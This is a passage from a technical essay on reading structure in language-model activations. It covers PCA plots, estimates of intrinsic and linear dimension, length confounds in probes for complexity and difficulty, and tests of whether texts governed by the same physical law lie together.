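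Different shapes often had similar stress values, so Tiblias and colleagues tested whether the differences were significant. They divided the data into ten parts, held out each part in turn and repeated the procedure five times. They then compared the rankings with a Friedman test, which checks whether any of the shapes differ, and a Nemenyi test, which compares them in pairs. They accepted a shape only if it had the best average score and differed significantly from every alternative.

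The theory of Karkada and colleagues suggests one reason for the close scores. In their account, the years lie on a curve made of many waves, and a suitable combination of these waves can approximate a straight line. They proved that a linear probe can recover an item's position from the leading components, with a relative squared error roughly inversely proportional to the number of components. The same activations can therefore form an arc on PC1 and PC2 and nearly a line in another projection.

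## Complexity and its confusion with length

Levels of complexity have an order, so their centroids may line up on a plot as years do. But researchers use "complexity" for several properties, and in ordinary writing most of them increase with text length. Centroids that line up from simple to complex may therefore reflect only the length of the texts.

### Six meanings of complexity

| Property | Definition | Lower | Higher |
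|---|---|---|---|
| Text length | Number of tokens | `F = k * x` | `pull_in_newtons = stiffness * stretch_in_metres` |
| Vocabulary rarity | How uncommon the words are | The spring is long. | The spring is taut. |
| Number of operations | Calculations that the text specifies | a, b, c, d | a + b + c + d |
| Depth of nesting | Longest chain of steps in which each needs the previous result | (a + b) × (c + d) | ((a + b) × c) + d |
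| Interacting variables | Quantities whose effects depend on one another | a + b + c | a × b × c |
| Difficulty | Share of the model's attempts that fail | 20 × 30 | 87 × 46 |

The two formulas that illustrate depth contain the same 11 symbols in a different order, but the first has a depth of two steps, because both sums can be done in the first step, while the second has a depth of three. The two lines of code differ in length only because their names do, and they have the same depth because each contains one multiplication.

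Sentences can also contain nested clauses. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built pairs such as "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting" and the same sentence with "that" in place of "and", which puts the second clause inside the first. They also distinguish formal complexity, such as depth, from processing complexity, the effort a reader needs. "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting" and "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" have the same depth, but people find the second harder.

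### Position and dimension

Complex texts may lie further along some direction than simple ones, and a set of them may also fill more dimensions. These two possibilities need different measurements. A plot coloured by complexity can show only the first, because it has two or three axes however many dimensions the texts fill.

A plot can mislead readers about which of two sets of texts varies more. Suppose that the activations for simple texts vary along three directions, with variance 4 in each, and those for complex texts vary along the same three and nine more, with variance 1 in each. Both sets have the same mean and a total variance of 12. If the sets are equally large, the pooled variance is 2.5 along each of the three shared directions and 0.5 along each of the others, so the first three components are the shared ones. The complex texts then appear as a tight ball inside a looser cloud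 of simple texts. A reader would probably conclude that the complex texts vary less, although they vary along four times as many dimensions.

Linear dimension is the number of principal components needed to reach some share of the variance, such as 99%, while intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point's place on a possibly curved surface. A circle of months has intrinsic dimension 1 but needs two components. The curve of a high-dimensional random walk also has intrinsic dimension 1, but it needs about 60 components to reach 99% of the variance.

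The usual estimator of intrinsic dimension, TwoNN, uses only each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, $r_1$ and $r_2$. If the points are evenly spread nearby, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. In $d$ dimensions, a ball with $1/\mu$ of that radius has $\mu^{-d}$ of the volume, so

$$P\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > \mu\right) = \mu^{-d} .$$

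On a line, about half of the points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as their nearest. In ten dimensions, only about one point in a thousand does. The estimator finds the dimension $d$ that best fits the observed ratios of these two distances.

### Sentences with adjustable freedom

In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) used both measures on sentences whose complexity they could control. Every sentence had 17 words and followed one template, in which a person of some nationality and job acts on an animal and then on another person. The template had 12 open positions, each with its own list of 50 words.

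In the freest version, they drew each of the 12 words independently. In the next, they drew neighbouring words in fixed pairs, so that, for example, a given adjective always came with the same noun, which left 6 independent choices. Groups of three left 4 choices, and groups of four left 3. Sentence length and word frequencies stayed the same throughout. To separate meaning from the variety of word combinations, they also made a copy of each data set with the words in each sentence shuffled.

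They recorded the last token's activation at every layer of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and seven Pythia models, on samples of 10,000 sentences. In the fully trained models, both the intrinsic dimension and the linear dimension rose with the number of independent choices. The intrinsic dimension was in the tens, while the linear dimension was in the hundreds or thousands and grew in proportion to the number of entries in the model's activation vectors.

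Shuffling the words raised the linear dimension and sharply lowered the intrinsic dimension. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues then compressed each data set with gzip, a standard program that shortens repeated strings regardless of their meaning. Compressed size had a rank correlation of 0.86 or more with linear dimension in seven of the nine models, and no significant correlation with intrinsic dimension in any. Pythia-160M was an outlier, with a correlation of −0.50 for linear dimension.

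Pythia's developers published copies of the models from various points in training, which show when the difference arises. Early in training, the freest shuffled sentences had a clearly higher intrinsic dimension than the most restricted ones. By about step 1,000, this gap had mostly disappeared, while the gap for sentences in normal order settled at around 25. The linear dimension showed no such change. The models also began to improve on language tasks at about step 1,000. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues conclude that linear dimension follows superficial complexity throughout training, whereas intrinsic dimension comes to follow the complexity of meaning.

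The models are from 2023 and 2024 and have at most 12 billion parameters, so the result may not extend to the much larger models of 2026. The study also used only a few templates, none with recursive nesting. Baroni and colleagues later tested six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, including newer ones from the Qwen and OLMo families. In all six, sentences joined by "that" had a higher intrinsic dimension than those joined by "and" from about the middle layers onwards. For the sentences about the potters, the harder version had the higher dimension only in earlier layers, and in four models the order reversed in later layers.

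They also skipped one layer at a time and checked whether the model still predicted the same next token. Skipping a layer generally disrupted the nested sentences more than the flat ones. This extends the finding about intrinsic dimension to depth, but they did not test the contrast with linear dimension. The highest intrinsic dimension in each data set also largely followed sentence length, and was highest for 100-word passages. Length does not affect the comparison between "and" and "that" because the sentences in each pair are equally long.

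### What the estimates of dimension measure

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that estimates of the intrinsic dimension of neural representations do not actually measure it. A network's layers can stretch distances only by a limited factor, and Schulte and Rügamer prove that such a map cannot raise the dimension of the data, just as stretching or folding a sheet of paper leaves it two-dimensional. Yet the estimates rise through the early layers of Llama, Mistral and Pythia models. In their experiments, the estimates closely followed a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over the principal components.

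This seems to conflict with the shuffling result, in which the linear and intrinsic measures diverged. The two findings may be compatible, because a 99% threshold includes many weak components that barely affect the evenness of the spread. The proof also concerns changes from one layer to the next, so two sets of texts may still differ meaningfully at a single layer, though a higher estimate is not literally a count of extra features.

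The choice of words can change which of two word classes has the higher intrinsic dimension. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) compared 10,000 passages ending in a noun with 10,000 ending in a preposition. In Qwen3-8B, the nouns had the higher dimension at nearly every layer, but they included more than 2,600 different words, while the prepositions included only about 43. When each class had 25 words and 400 passages per word, the prepositions had the higher dimension.

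This happens because activations for the same final word cluster together. If an estimator uses the $k$ nearest neighbours and more than $k$ passages end in each word, the neighbours mostly share the same final word, and the estimate measures how that word's activations vary with context. With fewer passages per word, the neighbours include other words, and the estimate reflects the variety of the vocabulary. For $N$ passages, the change begins at $N/k$ different words, or about 78 for 10,000 passages and 128 neighbours. The estimate falls as the vocabulary grows to that size, then rises as it grows further.

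Before shuffling, the sentences all end in one of 50 words for jobs, but afterwards they can end in a word from any list. TwoNN uses two neighbours, so both vocabularies are far below the point of change, and in that range more variety in the last word should lower the estimate. Some of the fall in the estimate after shuffling may come from the last word rather than the loss of meaning, unless every sentence ends with a full stop. The size of this effect is uncertain because Osman and colleagues mainly studied neighbourhoods of 16 or more.

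### Decoding difficulty from activations

In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained probes on 60 models to predict how hard a problem is from the model's activations before it starts to answer. They scored the probes by the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty on problems the probes had not been trained on. The best scores were 0.88 for school mathematics competitions and 0.81 for programming contests, where the difficulty labels came from human results. For simpler arithmetic problems, labelled by how often language models had solved them, the best score was only 0.58.

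The study reported no control for length, but it did test an intervention, adding multiples of the probe's direction to the activations of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Pushing the activations towards "easy" raised the model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark, shortened its answers and made it write more code. In the study's example, the unmodified model repeated one word until it reached the length limit, so part of the benefit may come from preventing such repetition. Other models may react differently.

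Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, compared the probes with simpler predictors. They used competition problems with both a difficulty rating from students' results and a success rate for each model. The figures below are rank correlations for two Qwen2.5-Math models and for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Predictor | Difficulty for students | Model's success rate |
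|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | 0.83–0.87 | 0.40–0.64 |
| Weighted word counts | 0.72–0.74 | 0.25–0.47 |
| Length of the question | 0.15 | 0.19–0.30 |

Length explains little of how difficult the problems in this set are for students, but the words alone explain much of it, perhaps because they reveal the topic. Difficulty for students also differs from difficulty for the model. As GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, it solved more problems, and the probe's score for predicting its success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40. Lugoloobi and colleagues sampled only five answers per problem from this model, so its success rates are coarse, which alone may make them hard to predict.

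The signal is much weaker under a stricter analysis. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, trained probes on mathematics problems that people had rated for difficulty, then computed the correlation that remained after controlling for prompt length, topic and the model's uncertainty about its first output token.

| Model | Correlation | After controls |
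|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.82 | 0.29 |

The three controls were applied together, so the table does not show how much of the drop is due to length. The probes did generalize to a second benchmark without retraining. Their average predicted difficulty rose with each of the five levels in all three models, but the correlations for single problems were only 0.25 to 0.47.

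In low-dimensional plots of the same kind of activations, easy and hard problems largely overlapped. Lee, Yin and colleagues report that an earlier study, *The LLM Already Knows* (2025), found difficulty visible in such plots for models that take images as well as text, but they could not see it with text alone. A probe can still score highly when the plots show little separation, because the difficulty direction may account for little of the variance, and features that are harder to compute may account for less of it.

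Lee, Yin and colleagues also amplified some attention heads and weakened others to make problems register as easier or harder. They report that this worked better than the same changes to random heads or to heads with similarly large outputs, but their figures only partly support this. On a probe trained on separate data, changing the chosen heads had a clearly larger effect than both controls in two of six tests, which were the attempts to make problems register as easier in the DeepSeek and Llama models. In the same test on Qwen, changing random heads had a larger effect than changing the chosen ones.

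*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) finds a link between difficulty and the geometry of activations during reasoning, after correcting for length. Removing all the difficulty information that a linear probe could decode left this link intact, and pushing activations along the probe's direction had no more effect than pushing them in random directions. A probe can therefore find a difficulty direction that has little effect on how the model reasons.

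In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-4B's activations to predict whether the model's first attempt at each of 444 programming tasks would pass its tests. The probe ranked a random success above a random failure 88% of the time. He then regressed prompt length out of each activation coordinate, fitting the regression only on the training tasks, and the figure fell to 84%. Length alone gave 66%. The regression removed only linear effects of length, but more flexible models given only the length did no better than 66%. Length alone therefore does not explain the result, but topic and vocabulary still could.

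### A design that separates complexity from length

The cleanest approach is to vary one kind of complexity across texts while keeping their length fixed. To vary depth, a researcher can take formulas with eight letters and seven operations and move only the brackets. Every formula then has the same 27 symbols, but the longest chain of steps can range from three to seven. These five levels are enough to make a chance ordering on one preselected axis unlikely. The token counts still need checking, because many tokenisers merge adjacent brackets, which are more common in deeply nested formulas. Putting spaces between the symbols may prevent the merging. Ending every text with the same phrase keeps the last token the same.

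Existing texts are harder to match for length. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compares mathematics problems with factual questions, and length alone initially predicted the category very strongly. Pairing each problem with a question of nearly the same length left only 20 usable examples. A looser method is to keep only texts within the range of lengths that all complexity levels share. *Imag-Eval* (2026) did this with prompts for image generators, keeping those of 50 to 77 tokens, about 100 per level. The generators' performance on most skills still fell as the prompts became more demanding, so length could not explain the whole decline.

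If some difference in length remains, a partial correlation can adjust for it. Let $z$ be a text's position along the direction, $c$ its complexity and $l$ its length. The correlation between position and complexity, given length, is

$$r_{zc\cdot l} = \frac{r_{zc} - r_{zl}\,r_{cl}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{zl}^2)(1-r_{cl}^2)}} .$$

If position correlates 0.9 with length and length correlates 0.8 with complexity, then position and complexity will correlate 0.72 even when complexity has no effect of its own. The partial correlation, which controls for length, is then zero. If the observed correlation were 0.80, the partial correlation would be 0.31. To control for token frequency as well, the researcher predicts both position and complexity from length and average token frequency, then correlates the residuals.

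Adjusting for length works poorly when complexity and length are almost perfectly correlated. If the correlation is 0.98, only 4% of the variance in complexity is independent of length, and the result depends on a few unusual texts.

The final test uses a law or format that was not involved in finding the direction. Springs and electrical resistors suit this well, because resistors connected end to end combine like springs side by side, and resistors side by side combine like springs end to end. Any nested network of eight springs therefore has a counterpart with eight resistors and the same depth.

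The researcher finds the direction using equations about springs, then projects activations from prose about resistors onto it and checks whether the five levels keep their order. The change of format and law may shift all the new texts together, so only their order matters. If the order holds for equations about resistors but disappears in prose, the direction probably reflects brackets rather than depth in general.

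## Whether texts governed by the same law lie together

A shared law is harder to detect in a plot than a shared format, because the text may contain no visible sign of it. Two texts about Hooke's law may have no words in common, and texts about different laws may use the same words and symbols. The geometry of activations reflects a law if the texts it governs lie closer to one another than to texts governed by other laws, and nothing else they share explains the closeness. The most likely other explanations are shared topic words, a shared algebraic form and a shared answer.

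### Four problems and three ways to pair them

| Problem | Subject | Formula | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone stretches a spring of stiffness 10 N/m by 0.5 m. Find the force in newtons. | Mechanics | F = kx | 5 |
| A current of 0.5 A flows through a 4 Ω resistor. Find the voltage in volts. | Electricity | V = IR | 2 |
| A 2 kg mass bounces on a spring of stiffness 8 N/m. Find the angular frequency in radians per second. | Mechanics | ω = √(k/m) | 2 |
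| A 0.4 H coil and a 0.1 F capacitor form a loop. Find the angular frequency in radians per second. | Electricity | ω = 1/√(LC) | 5 |

The last problem describes an LC circuit, in which charge flows back and forth between the plates of the capacitor. The charge $q$ obeys $L\ddot q = -q/C$, and the position of the mass obeys $m\ddot x = -kx$. Both are the oscillator equation $\ddot x = -\omega^2 x$ with different letters.

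Four problems can form two pairs in only three ways, and each alternative explanation predicts a different one. If the problems group by topic words, the stretched spring pairs with the bouncing mass, and the resistor with the LC circuit. If they group by algebraic form, the spring pairs with the resistor, because Hooke's law and Ohm's law are both simple products, and the mass pairs with the LC circuit. If they group by shared answers, the spring pairs with the LC circuit, and the resistor with the mass.

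If a law is a physical principle, the mass belongs with the stretched spring, since Hooke's law governs both, but topic words predict the same pair. If a law is a mathematical relation, the mass belongs with the LC circuit, but algebraic form also predicts that pair. Results on these four problems can therefore count against an explanation, but they can't establish that the model groups texts by law.

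More texts can separate the effect of a shared law from that of shared words or notation. One text could describe a diving board, which obeys Hooke's law for small bends, without mentioning springs. Another could ask how much springs cost, which doesn't involve Hooke's law. A third could describe the oscillator in different algebra, for example by stating that $\tfrac12 mv^2 + \tfrac12 kx^2$ stays constant, which contains no second derivative.

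Adding capacitors gives a finer test of whether similar notation explains which texts lie together. Ohm's law resembles Hooke's law only in form, because a resistor turns energy into heat while a spring stores it and gives it back. A capacitor stores energy as a spring does, but its law, $V = q/C$, looks less like $F = kx$ than $V = IR$ does. If Hooke's law texts lay closer to capacitor texts than to resistor texts, notation would be a poor explanation for their closeness.

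### Scientific fields separate easily

In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran abstracts from six scientific fields through 11 models and recorded the last token's activation at every layer. For each of the 15 pairs of fields, they fitted a flat boundary between the two sets of activations. In the final layers, the boundary separated most pairs perfectly. The usual exception was the pair of computer science and electrical engineering.

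A flat boundary proves little when there are few texts, so Saglam and colleagues excluded two fields with fewer than 4,000 abstracts. Randomly labelled points in $d$ dimensions generally stop being separable by a flat boundary at about $2d$ points, which is roughly 10,000 for the largest model in the study. Two fields with the study's maximum of 20,000 abstracts each are far above that number, but two with 5,000 each would be just below it.

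Technical terms explain only part of the separation between fields. When the researchers masked words, starting with the rarest, computer science and electrical engineering stopped being separable at 10%, but the other pairs remained highly separable up to 50–60%. The words left in a biology abstract may still differ from those left in a physics abstract.

Separation by scientific field is a much weaker result than separation by law. A boundary between physics and electrical engineering would probably separate the bouncing mass from the LC circuit, even though the same equation governs both. Separability is also a weak test. The same study presented identical questions with and without a one-sentence instruction to reason step by step, and these two sets were perfectly separable more often than the scientific fields were.

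The evidence comes from a supervised classifier in the full space. Saglam and colleagues left out low-dimensional plots because they often distort the geometry, so the study does not show whether the fields would separate on PC1 and PC2.

### The materials-science audit

Texts can also group by physical mechanism without the model organising them by their physics. Buehler (2026), in *Reading and Steering Representations of Materials-Science Mechanisms in an Open-Weight Language Model*, gave Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, 72 prompts about materials. The activations formed neighbourhoods specific to each mechanism, but when he audited the graph of neighbours, numerical comparison explained the grouping as well as physics did.

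Suppose, for example, that some questions are about grain size and others about load. Metals with finer grains are usually stronger, so if a question asks which of two samples is stronger, with grains of 10 and 50 micrometres, the answer is the one with the smaller number. A heavier load stretches a bar further, so if a question asks whether 10 or 50 kilograms stretches it more, the answer is the larger number. If every grain question follows the first pattern and every load question the second, grouping the questions by mechanism gives the same groups as sorting them by whether the answer is the smaller or larger number. A plot would show equally clear clusters coloured either way. Only prompts that pair a mechanism with the opposite answer, such as asking which sample is weaker, can tell the two groupings apart.

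Buehler next compared prompts that were identical except that the physical input changed in the opposite direction. Let $h_{\uparrow}$ be the activation when the input rises and $h_{\downarrow}$ the activation when it falls. The difference

$$\Delta h = h_{\uparrow} - h_{\downarrow}$$

removes any contribution that is the same in both prompts, such as a constant shift for topic or format. What remains should depend on the law. A rising input raises the output under a direct law, lowers it under an inverse law and leaves it alone under a neutral one.

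Across 60 relations, these differences put direct, neutral and inverse laws in the right order. They gave the correct direction for 39 of the 40 laws that had one. Forty independent coin flips would get at least 39 right about 4 times in 100 billion. The lexical controls were near chance, which suggests that the result doesn't come just from changing the word for the input's direction.

A test of direction cannot distinguish Hooke's law from Ohm's law, however, because both are direct relations. The result shows that the activations tracked the direction of each supplied relation, but not whether they also distinguish a proportional relation from a quadratic one. In a separate test, the activations' effect on the answer carried over when they were transferred to prompts with other mechanisms and answer formats, so at least part of this information was not specific to one kind of question.

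Buehler concludes that physical relations are more visible in controlled changes than in the activations themselves. A researcher can therefore plot one dot per matched pair, at the difference in activations $\Delta h$, instead of one per text. But the banana and shed experiment also used differences between paired prompts, and an irrelevant word still dominated the plot, so the pairs need careful matching.

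### Energy in forecasts of coupled springs

Simulated physics gives researchers more control, because they know the governing rule and every quantity in it. *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning* (Song, Bae and colleagues, 2025) simulated three masses on a line, joined by two springs, and had Qwen3-14B forecast their motion. The prompt described the task and then listed the positions as digits for 32 to 512 time steps. At each later step, the researchers gave the model the positions of the first two masses, and it predicted the position of the third. The model had not been trained on this task, and its forecasts improved with longer histories.

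They recorded the residual stream just before the model wrote the third position, and correlated each coordinate with known physical quantities. Correlations with kinetic and potential energy were strongest in the middle layers. These correlations grew with the length of the history and were higher for successful forecasts than for failed ones, while correlations with the third mass's position were higher for failed forecasts.

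This contrast suggests that successful forecasts involve more than copying recent positions. But the failed forecasts had mostly collapsed to a nearly constant output, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, so the contrast may partly reflect that kind of failure.

The correlation with total energy is harder to interpret. Friction-free springs conserve energy, so each trajectory has a single total energy, and the analysis used only 20 successful trajectories. If Qwen3-14B's 5,120 coordinates per layer were independent and varied mainly between trajectories, the strongest correlation between any of them and 20 random energies would be about 0.7. As a control, the researchers used random values of similar size, but this is adequate only if those values also stayed constant within each trajectory. Shuffling the energies among whole trajectories would be a stricter control. Kinetic and potential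 energy are less prone to such chance correlations because they change at every step.

Song and colleagues did not need PCA, because they already knew which quantities to look for. They also found no notable advantage from sparse autoencoders. Because they examined coordinates one at a time, they could have missed an energy direction spread thinly over many of them.

All the trajectories obey Hooke's law, so the study covers quantities within one law and does not compare laws. A small change to the set-up would allow that comparison. Coupled springs have exact electrical counterparts, so the same digits could follow a description of either springs or circuits, and any difference in the activations would then come from the subject alone. To vary the law instead, the description could stay the same while decaying numbers replace the oscillating ones.

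### Several methods for one oscillator

A model that predicts an oscillator well may use any of several calculations. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) trained small transformers from scratch to predict a simulated oscillator's next position $x$ and velocity $v$ from its earlier ones. The models had one to five layers, and each activation consisted of 2 to 32 numbers.

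One exact method multiplies the current state by a matrix, called the matrix exponential:

$$\begin{bmatrix} x_{n+1}\\ v_{n+1}\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}\cos\omega\Delta t & \tfrac{1}{\omega}\sin\omega\Delta t\\ -\omega\sin\omega\Delta t & \cos\omega\Delta t\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} x_n\\ v_n\end{bmatrix} .$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the time step. A model that uses this method should encode the entries of the matrix, which appear in neither its input nor its output. The other candidates were a Taylor expansion, which approximates the same matrix with powers of $\Delta t$, and a multistep method, which combines several earlier states.

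Probes found the quantities for all three methods. These quantities all depend on the same $\omega$ and $\Delta t$, and different methods can give similar values. At $\omega = 2$ and $\Delta t = 0.5$, for example, the top left entry of the exact matrix is 0.54, and a Taylor expansion up to the third power gives 0.50. If a model encodes one of the quantities, a probe may therefore easily recover the rest.

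Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used four criteria. A probe should be able to predict the quantity from the activations, and models that encode it better should also perform better. The quantity should explain most of the variance of some activation, and changing it inside the model should change the output predictably. They concluded that the models use the matrix exponential, which was the best encoded of the three and the most strongly related to performance.

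To test the variance criterion, the researchers used a reverse probe, which predicts the activation from the quantity. If the probe explains nearly all of the activation's variance, the quantity must also dominate the leading principal components, and PCA could reveal it without anyone specifying it in advance. The researchers still needed supervision to identify the quantity.

The same equation also describes small pendulum swings and LC circuits. These models received only numbers, so they had no topic words to group by, but they also could not distinguish a spring from a circuit.

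### Ellipses or forces

A model may represent a different law from the one that generated its data. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that, for planetary motion, which law a model represents depends on how much history it can use. They simulated planets moving around a fixed sun under Newton's law of gravity and trained transformers to predict the next position. A model could do this in Newton's way, by computing the force and updating the motion, or in Kepler's way, by fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing along it.

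| Positions available to the model | Force recovered by a probe ($R^2$) | Ellipse parameters recovered by a probe ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

An $R^2$ of 0.9 leaves 10% of the variance unexplained, 100 times the 0.1% left by an $R^2$ of 0.999. Two positions are enough to estimate the current motion, but noise in either one greatly changes a fitted ellipse. The ellipse is easier to estimate from 100 positions, and the models given that many also made the more accurate long forecasts. Good prediction is therefore not evidence that a model represents the force.

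A mass pulled towards a fixed centre by a spring-like force traces an ellipse, as a planet does. The spring force grows in proportion to distance, whereas gravity weakens with the square of distance. A model that represents orbits by their shape might place spring orbits near planetary ones, while a model that represents forces should keep them apart. If orbits under the two laws mixed on a plot, the model might be representing the paths accurately but not the forces that cause them.

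The evidence again comes from supervised probes, and Liu, Sanborn and colleagues note that probing requires knowing in advance what to look for. How coordinates are tokenized also matters. An earlier team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues examined that team's model and could recover a bin's true position with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. They argue that a model with such a poor map of space cannot compute distances accurately, let alone a force that depends on them.

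### Words that take the shape of a graph

PCA did reveal an imposed rule in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*. Park, Lee, Lubana and colleagues (2025) arranged unrelated words such as "apple" and "bird" on a grid. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B a long sequence of words generated by a random walk on the grid, so each word was a neighbour of the one before. The prompt never described the grid. They averaged the activations for each word and applied PCA to the averages. Once the context was long enough, the first two components showed the words arranged in that grid.

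The words have no prior connection to their places on the grid, so topic words cannot explain the arrangement. But when the days of the week, which already have a familiar order, were arranged in a scrambled ring, the first two components kept the calendar order and the new ring appeared only in later components. A plot of the first two components can therefore show an older association even when the activations also contain a rule given in the prompt.

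An experiment with a planted ring revealed a further problem with averages over a random walk. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) generated ordinary text with Gemma 2 2B while pushing its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction was a hidden state, which at each token stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. He then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on about 100 million tokens of this text, without giving it the states.

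He then computed a centroid for each state from the new model's activations. In layers 9 to 11, the eight centroids appeared in the exact order of the ring when plotted on the first two components. A model trained on text written without any pushing did not show this pattern.

Jerpelea calls this picture a trap. The activations of the first tokens after a switch from state 2 to state 3 may still contain traces of state 2, but these tokens count towards the centroid for state 3. Since the previous state is always a neighbour, this shifts every centroid towards its neighbours.

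A small calculation shows how little of this carry-over it takes. Suppose that the eight states have perpendicular directions $e_1$ to $e_8$ of equal length, so they have no order of their own, and that a share of each neighbour leaks into each centroid:

$$\mu_i = e_i + \tfrac{c}{2}\,(e_{i-1} + e_{i+1}) .$$

As with the months, the eigenvectors are waves around the ring. The wave that goes around $k$ times has variance proportional to $(1 + c\cos(2\pi k/8))^2$. Without carry-over ($c = 0$), all the waves have equal variance, so PCA does not favour a ring. If $c = 0.2$, so that each neighbour contributes a tenth of its vector, the two waves that go around once have the largest variance, together 39% of the total. They become PC1 and PC2, and the points form a perfect ring when plotted on them.

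To exclude carry-over, Jerpelea recomputed the centroids using only the part of each document before its first switch. The ring disappeared from the first two components. He then searched the other dimensions for a circle that visits the states in ring order. On such a circle, each centroid would lie near

$$a\cos\frac{\pi i}{4} + b\sin\frac{\pi i}{4} ,$$

where he chose the vectors $a$ and $b$ to match the centroids as closely as possible.

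This fit explained 38% of the variance among the centroids at layer 11. When he repeated it for all 2,520 orders of eight states on a ring, the true order ranked first. Chance would produce this at most about 0.5% of the time, even if he had chosen layer 11 as the best of the model's twelve. The true order ranked near the middle in the model trained on ordinary text and in a model trained on text in which the eight states could jump to any other state. The ring therefore seems to come from the order of the transitions.

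The ring is modest, though. Eight centroids span seven dimensions, so a plane chosen without regard to them would hold 2/7 (29%) of their variance on average. PCA did not show the ring because another plane held more variance, and the supervised fit found it because it specified the order to look for. Jerpelea calls the evidence correlational because he did not test whether the model's predictions depend on the ring.

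Carry-over could also affect the grid of words, because every word in the random walk follows one of its neighbours. An experimenter can't drop everything after the first switch there, since the walk moves at every step, but could instead show the model a long walk, then present the words in random order and record activations only during the random part. If the grid still appeared, that would be better evidence that the model had reorganised its representations of the words themselves.

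### Holding out a format and a subject

The best test of whether texts group by law combines the strengths of these experiments. Researchers find the grouping in some formats and one subject, then look for it in another format and another subject. Mechanics and electricity are convenient subjects because many of their relations match.

| Relation | Mechanics | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Force of a stretched spring | Voltage across a resistor |
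| Oscillation | Mass on a spring | LC circuit |
| Exponential decay | Speed of a ball slowing in oil | Charge of a capacitor draining through a resistor |
| Quadratic | Kinetic energy of a moving cart | Energy stored in a coil |
| Inverse square | Attraction between two planets | Attraction between two charges |

The researcher writes the same number of texts for each relation, subject and format, and draws the answers from the same set of numbers throughout. They compute five centroids, one for each relation, from mechanics texts in prose, equations and code, and subtract the mean of the five from each. They do the same for electricity texts in table format. If texts governed by the same law lie together, each electrical centroid should be nearest to the mechanical centroid for the same relation.

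Subtracting each set's mean removes the overall shift due to the new subject and format. Changing the subject removes most shared topic words, and changing the format removes shared notation, because a table of numbers contains no algebra. The probability of matching all five relations correctly by chance is 1/120, however many texts there are. With three relations it would be 1/6.

The matching should use the full activation space, and PCA is useful mainly for illustration. To make a plot, the researcher can fit the principal axes to the mechanical centroids and project the electrical texts onto them.

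Tables still allow a numerical shortcut like the one Buehler found. Proportional and quadratic columns rise, decaying and inverse-square columns fall, and oscillating columns do both. A model could partly distinguish the laws by tracking only whether the numbers rise or fall, so the informative comparisons are between laws whose columns move in the same direction, such as proportional and quadratic. Even these columns differ in their numerical patterns, so the baseline should be a simple classifier that uses only the numbers, evaluated on the same test. Repeating the procedure with each format held out in turn would also help, since prose texts have no column of numbers to track.

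If the grouping carries over to new formats within mechanics but not to electricity, the model may represent each physical principle separately, or it may rely on topic words. If it carries over to electricity only when both sets are equations, the most likely reason is shared notation. If it holds when both subject and format change, and outperforms the baseline, the activations contain something common to the spring and the resistor that doesn't come from the words or symbols used to describe them.

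## What a plot without visible structure shows

A null plot is a projection with no visible pattern by tag. The dots may form one shapeless cloud or clear clusters of mixed colours. The three-dimensional plot of the invented 720 texts, coloured by law, had clusters of mixed colours even though the activations encoded the law by construction. A model that does not encode the tag is only one of several possible causes of a null plot.

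| Cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not encode the tag | A small model has never learned Ohm's law | None is conclusive |
| Later components encode it | Format takes up the first three components | Look at further components, or train a probe on the full space |
| The encoding is nonlinear | The tag depends on a combination of several features | Train a nonlinear probe |
| Wrong token, pooling or layer | The recorded token comes before the relevant word | Repeat at other tokens and layers |
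| Too few texts | Noise varies more than the tag in this sample | Add texts, or use a method that uses the tags |
| Badly defined tag | "Complex" means long in some texts and nested in others | Have two people tag the texts independently |

A plot can also lack visible structure when the activations encode a tag nonlinearly. Suppose that each activation contains four numbers, each 0 or 1 at random, and that the tag is whether their sum is odd. The four numbers determine the tag. But if we plot any three of them, every corner of the cube holds odd and even texts in equal proportion, because the tag also depends on the fourth number. The odd and even texts also have the same centroid.

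PCA doesn't use tags, so a badly defined tag affects only the colours of the points. A text about a mass bouncing on a spring could have the tag "Hooke's law" or "oscillator equation". If the model groups such texts by equation and the researcher colours them by physical principle, the colours will look random even though the clusters are real.

### A feature that the network computes and the plot does not show

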